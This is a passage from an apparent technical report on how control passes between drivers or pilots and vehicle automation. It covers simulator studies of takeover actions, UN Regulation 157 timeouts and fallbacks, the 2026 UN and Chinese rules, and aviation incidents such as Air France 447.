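After the takeover request, the car needs an action it can treat as proof that the driver has taken control. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), at the Politecnico di Torino and Nord University in Norway, compared three such actions in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*. Thirty people aged 23 to 38 each made three drives in a simulated Level 3 car at 110 km/h. On each drive, only one action returned control: pressing a pedal, pressing a button on the steering wheel, or turning the wheel.

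The requests came five seconds before the car reached a junction where the driver had to leave or join a motorway. The last drive also included an emergency, with two crashed cars just around a bend. Ten people faced the emergency with each act.

| Act | Takeover time, leaving | Takeover time, joining | Takeover time, emergency | Average closest time to collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
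| Pedals | 1.61 s | 1.40 s | 1.04 s | 3.07 s | 0 |
| Button | 1.55 s | 1.69 s | 2.49 s | 1.35 s | 3 |
| Steering wheel | 2.66 s | 2.38 s | 2.00 s | 1.81 s | 1 |

The button worked well at junctions but was the slowest of the three in the emergency, where one driver took 6.64 seconds to press it. Karimi and colleagues suggest that people rarely use such a button and have to find it under stress. After pressing it, the driver still has to brake or steer to avoid a crash, whereas pressing the brake pedal confirms the takeover and slows the car at once. Of the 30 participants, 26 liked the pedals best.

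With ten drivers per act, the collision counts are weak evidence. If the button and the pedals were equally safe, all three collisions would still fall in the same group about a fifth of the time by chance. The difference in time to collision is more convincing because it was statistically significant. But nobody in the experiment had a film or phone to put down, and everyone practised the act just before using it.

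Drivers also take control in different ways depending on the situation. Karimi and colleagues describe an experiment by Louw and others in which people mostly braked in heavy fog but most often turned the wheel in light fog with no emergency. A car that accepts only one of these actions may therefore fail to respond to a frightened driver who does the other.

Deliberate steering may be better evidence than braking that a driver understands the scene, even if braking is faster. In a study by Zeeb and others, also in that review, a demanding mental task made steering responses slower and worse but had no significant effect on braking. People may be able to brake before they have understood the scene, while steering requires them to decide where to go. However, none of these experiments directly tested whether steering is better evidence of understanding.

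### Accidental confirmation

Accepting any touch of the controls makes takeovers quick, but it also lets people take over by accident. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, analysed 956 reported crashes in its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and sorted 467 of them into three patterns. In 111 of those 467, almost a quarter, the driver's input had inadvertently switched off Autosteer, the steering function, and the car left the road. The count doesn't show how many accidental inputs ended harmlessly, but it shows that such control gaps occur outside the laboratory.

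The simplest guard against accidental takeover is a threshold that small movements don't reach. Azimi and colleagues counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel one degree or moved a pedal 1% of its travel, while many researchers require two degrees of steering or 10% braking. They chose their values to exclude sensor noise, but a knee against the wheel could easily exceed them. With a high threshold, however, a driver who has to push hard against the automation may swerve when it suddenly disengages.

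A car can instead require two signs that are rarely both wrong at once, such as a steering input from someone whose hands are on the wheel and whose eyes are on the road. Rules for Level 3 cars include conditions of this kind. An elbow bumping the wheel then doesn't count as taking control unless the driver also happens to be holding the wheel and looking ahead. Checking for both signs takes time, so a design might accept hard braking immediately and apply the stricter test to a light touch of the wheel.

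Whatever test the car uses to detect a takeover, the driver should notice when the automation stops steering. A distinct sound at that moment gives someone who has bumped the wheel a chance to grab it. The car can also keep checking for a moment whether anyone is holding the wheel. If nobody is, it can treat the takeover as a mistake and resume steering if it still can.

### How pilots exchange the controls

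Two pilots face the same problem when either could be flying. Flight instructors in the United States teach a three-step spoken exchange. The pilot who is flying says "You have the flight controls" and keeps flying. The other pilot takes hold of the controls and answers "I have the flight controls". The first pilot then lets go and repeats "You have the flight controls". Pilots often also look to check whose hands are on the controls.

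The first phrase offers control but doesn't transfer it, so if the other pilot doesn't hear it, the first pilot is still flying the aircraft. The second pilot's reply confirms that the first can safely let go, and the first pilot's repetition confirms that nobody else is still moving the controls. If engine noise drowns out the repetition, the pilots may briefly doubt whether both of them are flying, but the second pilot already has hold of the controls and uses them without waiting for it. This avoids the gap in control that can occur when a receiver waits for a third message before acting.

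Saying "I have the flight controls" also tells the other pilot more than touching the wheel does. A pilot can easily bump the wheel by accident but will rarely say the phrase by accident. Both pilots have practised the phrases and know that the speaker is accepting responsibility for the next action. A pilot who hears a hesitant or muddled reply can keep flying and ask again.

Handovers with a machine lack much of this. The car's request resembles the opening phrase, and a press on the brake serves as the reply, but the car has to infer whether the driver meant it as one. The car could ask for the spoken phrase instead, but it would have to distinguish the driver's voice from a passenger's or a film's, and a half-awake driver might give the right answer out of habit. Speaking also takes a second or two, which the driver in the emergency above didn't have. An autopilot that disconnects because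 it can no longer fly the plane gives up control before anyone has replied.

### Handing control to the machine

When a driver switches automation on, the system can stay off if any of its activation conditions fails, as Drive Pilot did. The driver may still let go of the wheel before the system is steering. Suppose the driver presses the button at 110 km/h and lets go half a second later, but the system needs two seconds to start. Nobody steers for a second and a half, and the car travels 46 metres in that time. If the system doesn't start at all, nobody steers until the driver notices.

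A display can easily cause this kind of mode confusion. Wan and colleagues used a simulator with four screens: automation unavailable, automation available, automation active, and takeover needed. A driver who glances at the dashboard could mistake "available" for "active" and wrongly believe that the car is driving itself.

Assistance that is "on" may also cover only steering or only speed, as it did for 16.3% of driving time in the recordings from *BATON*. If a driver believes that both are on when only the cruise control is working, the car holds its speed and drifts out of its lane. An accidental knock to the wheel can also cause this by switching off the steering assistance while the cruise control stays on. Turning both off together would make the change more obvious, since the car would start to slow down.

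The sensors that check readiness can also help catch a driver's mistaken belief that the automation is on. If it is off and the driver's hands leave the wheel, the car can sound an alarm at once, without inferring how aware the driver is. This mistake is therefore easier to catch than a mistaken belief that the driver is ready, as long as the monitoring stays on during manual driving.

### Sharing the steering

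Instead of passing control at a single moment, a car can let the driver's steering count for more and more while its own counts for less. In the simplest version,

steering angle = a × driver's angle + (1 − a) × car's angle,

where a is the driver's share of authority and rises from 0 to 1. The car can raise it on a fixed schedule, or faster when the driver is steering well. Some designs mix the two commands in software. Others let the driver and a motor push on the same wheel, so that the driver can feel what the automation is trying to do.

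Gradual takeover improved steering and reduced effort in the lane-change tests mentioned earlier. This makes sense for a planned transfer on a clear road, where the driver and the automation are steering toward the same path and the automation can smooth out the driver's first clumsy corrections.

When the driver and the automation disagree, blending their inputs weakens the driver's response. Suppose the driver's share of control rises evenly over four seconds. The driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle the car has not detected, while the automation steers 2 degrees right to stay in the lane.

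| Time since the start | Driver's share | Resulting steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 2° right |
| 1 s | 25% | 1° left |
| 2 s | 50% | 4° left |
| 3 s | 75% | 7° left |
| 4 s | 100% | 10° left |

For the first two-thirds of a second, the car turns right although the driver is steering left. At 110 km/h, it travels 61 metres before the driver has half of the authority. A design can avoid this by giving the driver full authority as soon as the two commands differ sharply. But then a hard accidental knock also gives the driver full authority, which brings back the problem of distinguishing deliberate steering from accidental contact.

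Blending also makes it harder for either side to judge what the other is doing. A driver whose hands rest on a correctly turning wheel may believe they are steering when the motor is supplying most of the force. The car measures the force from the driver's hands but can't easily distinguish guiding the wheel from following it. If the automation then fades out on schedule, it may hand the last of the steering to someone who has not yet started to drive. Attentive drivers in the lane-change tests welcomed the reduced effort, but effort is also one of the few signs a car can use to detect that someone has taken over.

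Shared control also leaves responsibility unclear, since at a 50% share the action belongs to both the driver and the automation. A car can limit the doubt by keeping the period of shared control short, displaying the driver's share throughout, and handing over fully only after the driver makes a correction that the automation did not.

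## When nobody answers: timeouts and fallbacks

If nobody answers a takeover request, the car can keep driving, stop or give up control. For Level 3 cars, UN rules set the response in advance. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods without driver input. It took effect on 22 January 2021, and the UN treaty register lists 57 parties. The regulation first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. A Council of the EU document lists it among the regulations due for further amendment in June 2026, so details of the 2023 text may have changed since.

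### The protocol as a state machine

Engineers often describe a protocol as a *state machine*, meaning that the system is always in one of a few states and only certain events move it to another. The regulation is written as numbered paragraphs, but its rules on handing over control can be described as a state machine with six states.

| State | What the car does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
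| Off | Leaves the driving to the driver | The driver switches the system on and every condition holds |
| Active | Drives and monitors the driver | The driver takes over, the driver seems unavailable, or the car needs to hand over |
| Availability warning | Drives and warns the driver | The driver responds, or the car issues a request after 15 s at most |
| Request | Drives and steps up the warning within 4 s | The driver takes over, or the car starts to stop after 10 s at the earliest |
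| Minimum risk manoeuvre | Slows to a stop with its hazard lights on | The driver takes over, or the car reaches a standstill |
| Stopped | Stays where it is with the system off | The driver drives away manually |

Unless something serious breaks, the system keeps driving until someone takes over or the car has stopped, even if nobody responds. Because of the Two Generals' Problem, a handover rule can guarantee no gaps in control or no overlaps, but not both. The regulation is designed to prevent gaps, so some overlaps and unnecessary stops will occur.

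### Checking the driver before and during the drive

The system may start only if the driver deliberately activates it and is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have passed its self-check, with no fault that affects safe operation, and the recorder that logs its exchanges with the driver must be working. Weather and road conditions must be suitable, and the road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If any of these conditions fails during the drive, the car must normally issue a takeover request at once.

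A driver must have met at least two criteria within the last 30 seconds to count as available. The regulation's examples are using a control that only the driver can reach, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movements of the head or body. These show that the driver is awake, but not that they are following the traffic, so a driver engrossed in a film will still count as available, as Level 3 intends.

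A car may judge both blinking and eye closure from the same camera, so dark glasses can prevent it from monitoring either. The regulation requires a car that can monitor fewer than two criteria to warn the driver immediately. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, the car issues a takeover request. It must skip the warning and issue the request immediately if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

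These allowances can add up to 55 seconds. Suppose a driver loses consciousness, still belted and upright, just after meeting both criteria. The car may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn for 15 and wait another 10 after the request. At 130 km/h it would cover almost two kilometres before it began to stop. For most of that distance it would be driving normally, within its limits. The danger is that it could reach one of those limits while nobody can take over. Carmakers can shorten the delay, since the regulation lets a car classify the driver as unavailable at any time.

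### Ten seconds of driving on

A takeover request must combine a visual signal with sound, vibration or both. Within four seconds it must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as brief braking. The car must also shut off any film or game on its built-in screens as soon as the request begins. It cannot do the same on a phone, which Zhang and colleagues found delays drivers more than a built-in screen does.

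The car keeps driving during the request. It may slow down, but it should stop only if the situation requires it, for example because traffic ahead has stopped.

The regulation requires the car to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, but sets no maximum. Judging by the Braunschweig simulator study, most people who are awake should manage to take over in that time. A slower driver will feel the car begin to brake and can still take over, but if the driver is unconscious, the wait only delays the stop.

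### What counts as taking over

The regulation accepts three kinds of confirmation after a request:

- *Using the off switch.* The switch needs protection against accidents, such as a long press or a double press. The car must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering, for instance by checking for hands on the wheel.
- *Overriding the system.* The driver steers, brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel.
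- *Taking hold of the wheel while attentive.* The driver must be looking mainly at the road ahead, be looking at the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task. Any one of these is enough.

Pressing the brake without holding the wheel does not switch the system off. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the car follows the driver's braking, keeps steering and issues a takeover request. A frightened driver with a phone in one hand can slow the car immediately without leaving it unsteered. This overlap is planned, and it also prevents an accidental kick of the pedal from leaving the car unsteered.

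The attention test applies only to the weakest evidence, a hand on the wheel. A capable driver whose sunglasses block the camera can therefore still take control by steering or pressing the switch. But someone who wakes confused, grabs the wheel and brakes hard will also get control, without any test of attention.

Steering counts as an override only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, and the threshold must vary with the driver's attentiveness. A carmaker can require more force from a driver who is looking away, so a knee bumping the wheel is less likely to end automated driving.

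According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but later paragraphs allow two exceptions. The car may weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre is over. In those few seconds the system has final control, even if the driver is fully alert and has seen something the sensors missed.

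Once the driver has taken over, the car must not switch automatically to any assistance that continuously steers or controls speed. Otherwise the driver might mistake Level 2 assistance for the Level 3 system they were just using. Emergency braking and stability control stay on, and the car may gradually reduce some steering support while the driver gets used to steering again.

### The minimum risk manoeuvre

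If no confirmation comes, the car starts its minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It must head for the lowest-risk place it can reach, such as an emergency lane, the hard shoulder or, failing those, its own lane. After stopping, it may not move again without manual input, and the system cannot restart until the driver has switched the engine off and on.

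Any system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. Normally it waits three seconds before the first lane change, and it signals with an indicator instead of the hazard lights. The regulation also allows more disruption to other road users than in an ordinary lane change. A car with an unresponsive driver may make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² for a car overtaking for convenience. If the car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, the gap behind it may shrink to the distance it covers in half a second instead of a full second, which at 90 km/h is 12.5 metres instead of 25.

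A needless fallback does less harm when the car can reach the hard shoulder than when it can only stop in its lane. A car that can reach the shoulder can therefore refuse handovers more often when the driver's readiness is in doubt.

### How far ahead the request must come

For a planned limit, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the limit even if the driver never responds. If v is the speed in metres per second, and the car waits ten seconds at constant speed before braking at 4 m/s², it needs

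distance = 10v + v² / (2 × 4).

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, this comes to 361 + 163 = 524 metres.

| Speed | Covered in 10 s | Covered while stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

These are minimum distances. A car heading for the hard shoulder may need longer to find a gap. But slowing during the request shortens the distance considerably. If the car slows by 1 m/s every second from the start of the request, it begins the final stop at 94 km/h and needs 396 metres in all.

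The formula gives drivers who answer late less protection than those who never answer. Someone who takes over in the tenth second at 130 km/h and holds that speed has 4.5 seconds before reaching the limit. At 60 km/h the same person has only 2.1 seconds, because the car would have needed less room to stop. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, slower drivers preferred a buffer of 5.3 seconds. A carmaker that wants to give them this buffer must send the request earlier than the regulation requires.

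### Limits the car cannot foresee

The regulation's examples of unplanned limits include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. For these, the car only has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. No rule could require an earlier request, since the car cannot respond to something it has not yet detected.

Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h when its sensors detect a barrier across the lane 200 metres ahead. It would reach the barrier in 5.5 seconds, before the ten seconds had passed. To stop in time at 4 m/s², it must start braking within 37 metres, or about one second, while the request is still sounding.

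The regulation covers this by making the car responsible for avoiding the obstacle. At any speed the system operates at, the car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without help. If preventing a collision would require braking at 5 m/s² or more, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or steering around the obstacle. The system continues to operate afterwards. In most of the simulator studies of takeover time, the driver had five or seven seconds to avoid the crash, but a car that meets the regulation should not depend on the driver to do that.

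Fog and missing lane markings are harder because the car has nothing to stop behind. It may have to drive for much of the ten seconds in conditions it was not built for, and it must adapt its speed to them. If it makes a minimum risk manoeuvre without visible markings, it has to use the surrounding traffic and the layout of the road to choose a path.

The ten-second wait does not apply to severe failures. If the electronic control unit fails, the power supply is lost, the brakes stop working properly or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, the car may begin its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. A car in this condition may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still try to let the driver take over safely. One failed sensor does not normally count as severe, so it leads to an ordinary takeover request.

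### Stopping in a live lane

Even a car that can change lanes may end up stationary in traffic. There may be no hard shoulder or no gap in the next lane, or the fault that triggered the stop may have disabled the sensors it needs to detect traffic behind it. The regulation then requires it to stop in its own lane.

The danger of a stopped car depends mostly on the speed of the traffic behind it. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 147 metres to stop from 130 km/h, but only 45 metres from 60 km/h. On a fast motorway, a bend or a lorry that swerves aside late could easily hide the stopped car until it is too late to stop, whereas in a jam most drivers behind are already moving slowly. It is therefore reasonable to require lane-change ability only above 60 km/h.

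The occupants may also be in danger after the stop. If the driver is ill, the occupants may be unable to move the car or get out safely. If the driver was just slow to respond, they have to pull away from a standstill into fast traffic. A stopped car is a *minimum* risk only compared with one that keeps going with nobody fit to drive it.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted wider regulations that extend to fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two parallel texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale under a 1958 agreement, and global technical regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States.

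Neither text automatically applies to cars on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to No. 185, which will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object. No. 185 was therefore still a draft in early December. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start putting some or all of the global technical regulation into national law, and must notify the forum in writing if it finds it can't.

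The new rules approach safety differently from No. 157. They rest on a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on this argument, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests.

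Letting each manufacturer justify its own timeout suits rules that must cover everything from small city vehicles to heavy lorries, since one timeout would hardly be right for all of them. But drivers may find it harder to learn what to expect, because someone who changes cars may have to learn a new figure. A fixed ten seconds could at least become a convention that drivers know in advance.

### What a car must verify before it lets go

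AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* summarises the new rules, which divide automated driving features into two types. ADSF-1 features need a *fallback user*, a person who resumes control on request, while ADSF-2 features operate without one. The definition in *Fallback user* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, also requires that the person be able to step in within a time that suits whatever else the car allows them to do. Before an ADSF-1 feature transfers control, it must verify that the fallback user is ready. If there is no such user, or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, the new term for the state a fallback should reach.

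The drafts call a person who is ready to receive control "suitably engaged". According to drafting documents summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, one test is whether the person is looking at the area relevant to driving. The accompanying guidance divides that area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one of these zones may be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. The text also requires contact with the steering wheel, as a later request to replace that requirement shows.

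Under No. 157, the system likewise checks hands and gaze when a driver takes hold of the wheel after a request. The new wording may be looser in one respect, because a driver who looks at the instrument display but not the road could count as engaged.

### Unfinished rules on silence

Some governments already want the new rules to be clearer about what happens when time runs out. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, submitted amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The amendments had not been adopted by early December, but they point to gaps in the text.

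One amendment would require the car to abandon the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the user is not suitably engaged when time runs out. If the user had started the handover, the car could keep driving instead. In both cases, it would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended, and why. Without that message, a driver who had reached for the wheel too late might believe they were in control.

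Another amendment would define when the timeout starts. The adopted wording is unclear about when a handover initiated by the car begins, and the amendment specifies that an early notice to get ready does not count. This matters for the two-stage warnings that worked well at zebra crossings. If the first notice started the timeout, a carmaker that warned drivers early would use up their time before the actual request to take over.

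The group also wants the car to reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and to increase it again if the vehicle responds unsafely. This would help a driver who oversteers in the first seconds, but the car would also have to judge whether a sudden swerve is a mistake or a response to something the car has not detected. This problem makes blended steering risky in emergencies.

Two more amendments concern people who are not ready. One would stop an ADSF-2 feature from starting a handover at the request of someone in the car unless the car could establish that the person was available to drive. The other would require the car to switch off films and other activities it provides as soon as a handover begins. No. 157 has always required this for on-board screens.

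The stop also raises open questions. In a separate paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom asks how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, and what a car must do after reaching one. The engineering body SAE objected to a passage in the draft guidance that seemed to let ADSF-2 features meet a lower standard. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE states that both types must aim to stop in a safe place, in line with traffic law, after leaving the conditions they were designed for. The forum may adopt the finished guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

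### China's standard and the market for Level 3

China has gone further towards binding rules. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, covers cars, buses and lorries at Level 3 and at Level 4, which needs no fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user of a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the vehicle must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but are more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

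A standard with a set date defines what carmakers must build if they want to sell Level 3 cars, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. Volkswagen's road tests in Hefei are part of the preparation for these cars.

In Europe, by contrast, Mercedes-Benz and BMW have dropped the two best-known Level 3 systems from new models. The reasons given were limited use and weak demand. Customers understandably hesitated to pay for something that helped mainly in traffic jams. The withdrawals don't show that drivers failed to take over when asked, but a few years of slow driving in jams also can't show that the ten-second protocol would work at 130 km/h.

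The Level 2 systems that replaced them need no timeout because the driver always remains responsible. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* criticises the most capable of these, which it calls "Level 2++", because people pay less attention as the car does more of the driving. ETSC's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, objects that drivers may have to step in within a split second after a long period of watching. A Level 3 driver who looks away has at least ten seconds after an ordinary request before the car begins to stop, while a Level 2 driver who does the same may have no time to react.

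## Transfers with no notice: lessons from aircraft and cars

Airline pilots have long dealt with automation that can stop at any moment and leave a person to take over at once, and Level 2 drivers now face the same kind of transfer. Pilots train for it and work in pairs, and flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what each pilot did, second by second.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes before the trouble began. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying and the other co-pilot was monitoring.

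The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings suddenly disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

| Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The flying pilot says "I have the controls" |
| 2 s | The aircraft has rolled 8.4° to the right with no input on either sidestick |
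| 4–5 s | The flying pilot's sharp nose-up input briefly sets off the stall warning |
| 11 s | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects full thrust and makes more nose-up inputs |
| About 1 min 35 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
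| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Flight 447 climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, and its nose stayed up for most of the fall.

The handover followed the normal procedure. The flying pilot claimed the controls aloud, the other pilot acknowledged it, and a person was flying the aircraft almost immediately. But the exchange confirmed only who had the controls, and neither pilot yet knew why the autopilot had disconnected.

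### How much the abrupt transfer explains

The BEA attributes the flying pilot's first inputs largely to surprise. Little changes during a cruise, so an alarm would startle any crew. The aircraft also began to handle differently just as the pilot took over, because the flight computers had switched to a backup mode in which the sidestick controlled roll more directly and the usual stall protection was gone. Neither co-pilot had been trained in flight to handle an airliner manually at that altitude.

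The BEA finds the pilot's first reaction fairly easy to understand, but it can offer only possible reasons why the pilot kept raising the nose. Surprise doesn't explain it, because the initial upset had mostly passed before the nose went up again. About 44 seconds after the disconnection, the pilot had the roll under control and had brought the nose down from 11° to about 6°, though the aircraft was slower and higher than before.

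Earlier flights also suggest that the abrupt transfer was not enough by itself to cause the crash. The BEA studied other crews that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and found that none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre. Even so, none of the known cases had involved a serious departure from the flight path.

The displays made the problem harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds conflicted, but the cockpit screens listed only the consequences, such as the lost autopilot and the changed control mode. The flight director, the bars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, vanished and reappeared several times and sometimes directed the pilot to raise the nose as the stall approached. Worse, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the pilot lowered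 the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, the pilot responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

The pilots had trained for different symptoms. They had practised stalls at low altitude, when they expected the stall warning, and their simulator session on unreliable airspeed had produced none of the messages that now filled the screen. Neither pilot called for the procedure that covered their situation.

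The pilots also coordinated poorly. The captain had left the cockpit without naming a deputy in front of both co-pilots, and the more experienced one, who was monitoring and not flying, gradually took the lead. The monitoring pilot could not easily see the flying pilot's sidestick movements, and the flying pilot never stated an intended flight path. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot took control, and the flying pilot took it back almost at once without saying anything.

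These causes can't be fully separated. According to the passage quoted in AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of cooperation "fed on each other". But the abrupt transfer mainly explains the first seconds, and the rest of the minute depended much more on displays, training and teamwork. A message that the airspeed was unreliable would have explained the disconnection to the crew, as a car does when it tells its driver that fog triggered the request to take over.

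### Compensation that hides a problem

Bainbridge's warning that automation can hide a developing fault applies to autopilots too. If something pushes the aircraft off course with increasing force, the autopilot increases its correction to match, and the crew sees a steady flight path until the autopilot disconnects.

This happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747SP over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. The outer engine on the right wing lost power at 41,000 feet, so the remaining engines pulled the nose to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder to counter this, so it held the wings roughly level by turning the control wheel further and further left as the aircraft slowed. The crew was concentrating on the engine and the falling speed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled right and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.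 Two people suffered serious injuries.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The control wheel's position was a visible clue, but someone had to look at it and work out what it meant.

A pilot's own actions can also lead an autopilot to build up a hidden correction. During an approach to Helsinki in January 1989, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally switched the autopilot to its go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb. The pilot pushed the control column forward for ten seconds to stop the nose from rising. Meanwhile the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, moved from 5.5° to 8° nose-up. The autopilot then disconnected without the crew noticing, leaving the aircraft set to pitch up.

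Control engineers have a technique for avoiding a jolt when one controller replaces another, called *bumpless transfer*. Suppose an operator has opened a heating valve to 40%, and an automatic controller is waiting to take over. A common type of controller sets the valve to

output = K × error + I,

where the error is the distance from the target temperature, K is a fixed sensitivity, and I is a correction that accumulates over time. If the room is 5 degrees too cold and K is 2% per degree, the first term is 10%. If I has meanwhile grown to 60%, the controller will jump the valve from 40% to 70% as soon as it takes over. To prevent this, engineers make the waiting controller track the valve and set I to 40 − 10 = 30%. The new output then starts at exactly 40% and changes gradually from there.

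When control passes from automatic to manual, a plant's manual control can start from the last automatic setting, but a pilot's hands can't be preset this way. The nearest equivalent is to *trim* the aircraft, adjusting its surfaces so that it flies steadily with nobody pushing on the controls. If the autopilot can't trim a force away, as in the 747, the pilot has to supply the missing push the instant the autopilot disconnects, and needs to know its size and direction beforehand.

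A smooth transfer can hide a problem that a jolt would have revealed to the person taking over. Something similar happened on Flight 447 after the handover. While the pilot was raising the nose, the stabiliser moved automatically from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there until the end. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder on the stick as the aircraft slows, which warns of an approaching stall. In Flight 447's backup mode, that warning was missing. It would help to match the outputs and also show how much correction the automation is applying. An alert that the autopilot was using most of its available roll correction could have reached the 747's crew while they still had time to use the rudder.

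### Two pilots on the controls

On 5 April 2022 an Air France Boeing 777 from New York was approaching Paris in low cloud. According to FlightGlobal, the crew had switched off the autopilot at 1,670 feet. The co-pilot was flying by hand and could see nothing outside. BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* describes how the co-pilot, surprised by a 6° bank, broke off the landing. Both pilots then worked the controls at the same time for 53 seconds. They eventually regained control of the flight path and landed on another runway.

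BEA's *Dual inputs* explains that the captain was surprised by how quickly the nose rose when the co-pilot pulled up, and pushed it down. The two control columns are normally linked, so each pilot could feel the other's force. But a pilot can't tell from a stiff column who is pushing on it, and one who already suspects a problem could mistake the resistance for a fault. BEA found no fault in the flight controls. The instruments showed what the aircraft was doing but not which pilot had commanded it, and the pilots couldn't see the horizon.

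The columns are designed to separate if one jams, so that the other still works. On the 777 they separate in pitch when the opposing forces differ by more than 23 kilograms, and the pilots pushed hard enough to keep them apart for 12 seconds. While the columns are separated, the aircraft follows the average of their positions. If one pilot pulls back by 10 degrees and the other pushes forward by 6, the elevators respond as they would to a pull of 2 degrees. Blended steering with half the authority on each side averages inputs in the same way, but here nobody intended to share control.

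The ATR 72, a turboprop airliner, responds differently. After its two control columns separate, each controls the elevator on its own side, and the pilots cannot reconnect them in flight. In 2014, two pilots moved the controls of an ATR 72 in opposite directions while descending into Sydney, after the captain had taken hold of the controls without saying so. The manoeuvre overloaded the tail, caused substantial damage and injured a cabin crew member.

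Airbus sidesticks are independent, so neither pilot can feel the other's input, but the aircraft gives a visual and a spoken warning when both sticks are moving. In 2022, Air France found 0.4 cases of simultaneous input per 1,000 flights on its 777s, which have linked control columns, against 0.44 reported on its Airbus fleet. Linked columns don't seem to make simultaneous input much rarer, though the airline counted cases differently on the two fleets. Most of the 777 cases were brief corrections during take-off or landing. Pilots reported the Airbus cases more often, probably because the warning had alerted them.

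In all three incidents that BEA describes, the captain was monitoring and reached for the controls when danger seemed imminent. The usual spoken exchange is the only safeguard on these aircraft, and people are most likely to skip it when they are frightened. Even speaking may not be enough, since in one of the three incidents, in French Polynesia, both pilots kept moving the controls after the captain had announced the takeover.

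### Drivers who have to notice for themselves

The driver of a Level 2 car may have to take over without any request. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) opened the second stage of the investigation, EA22-002, and examined 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles.

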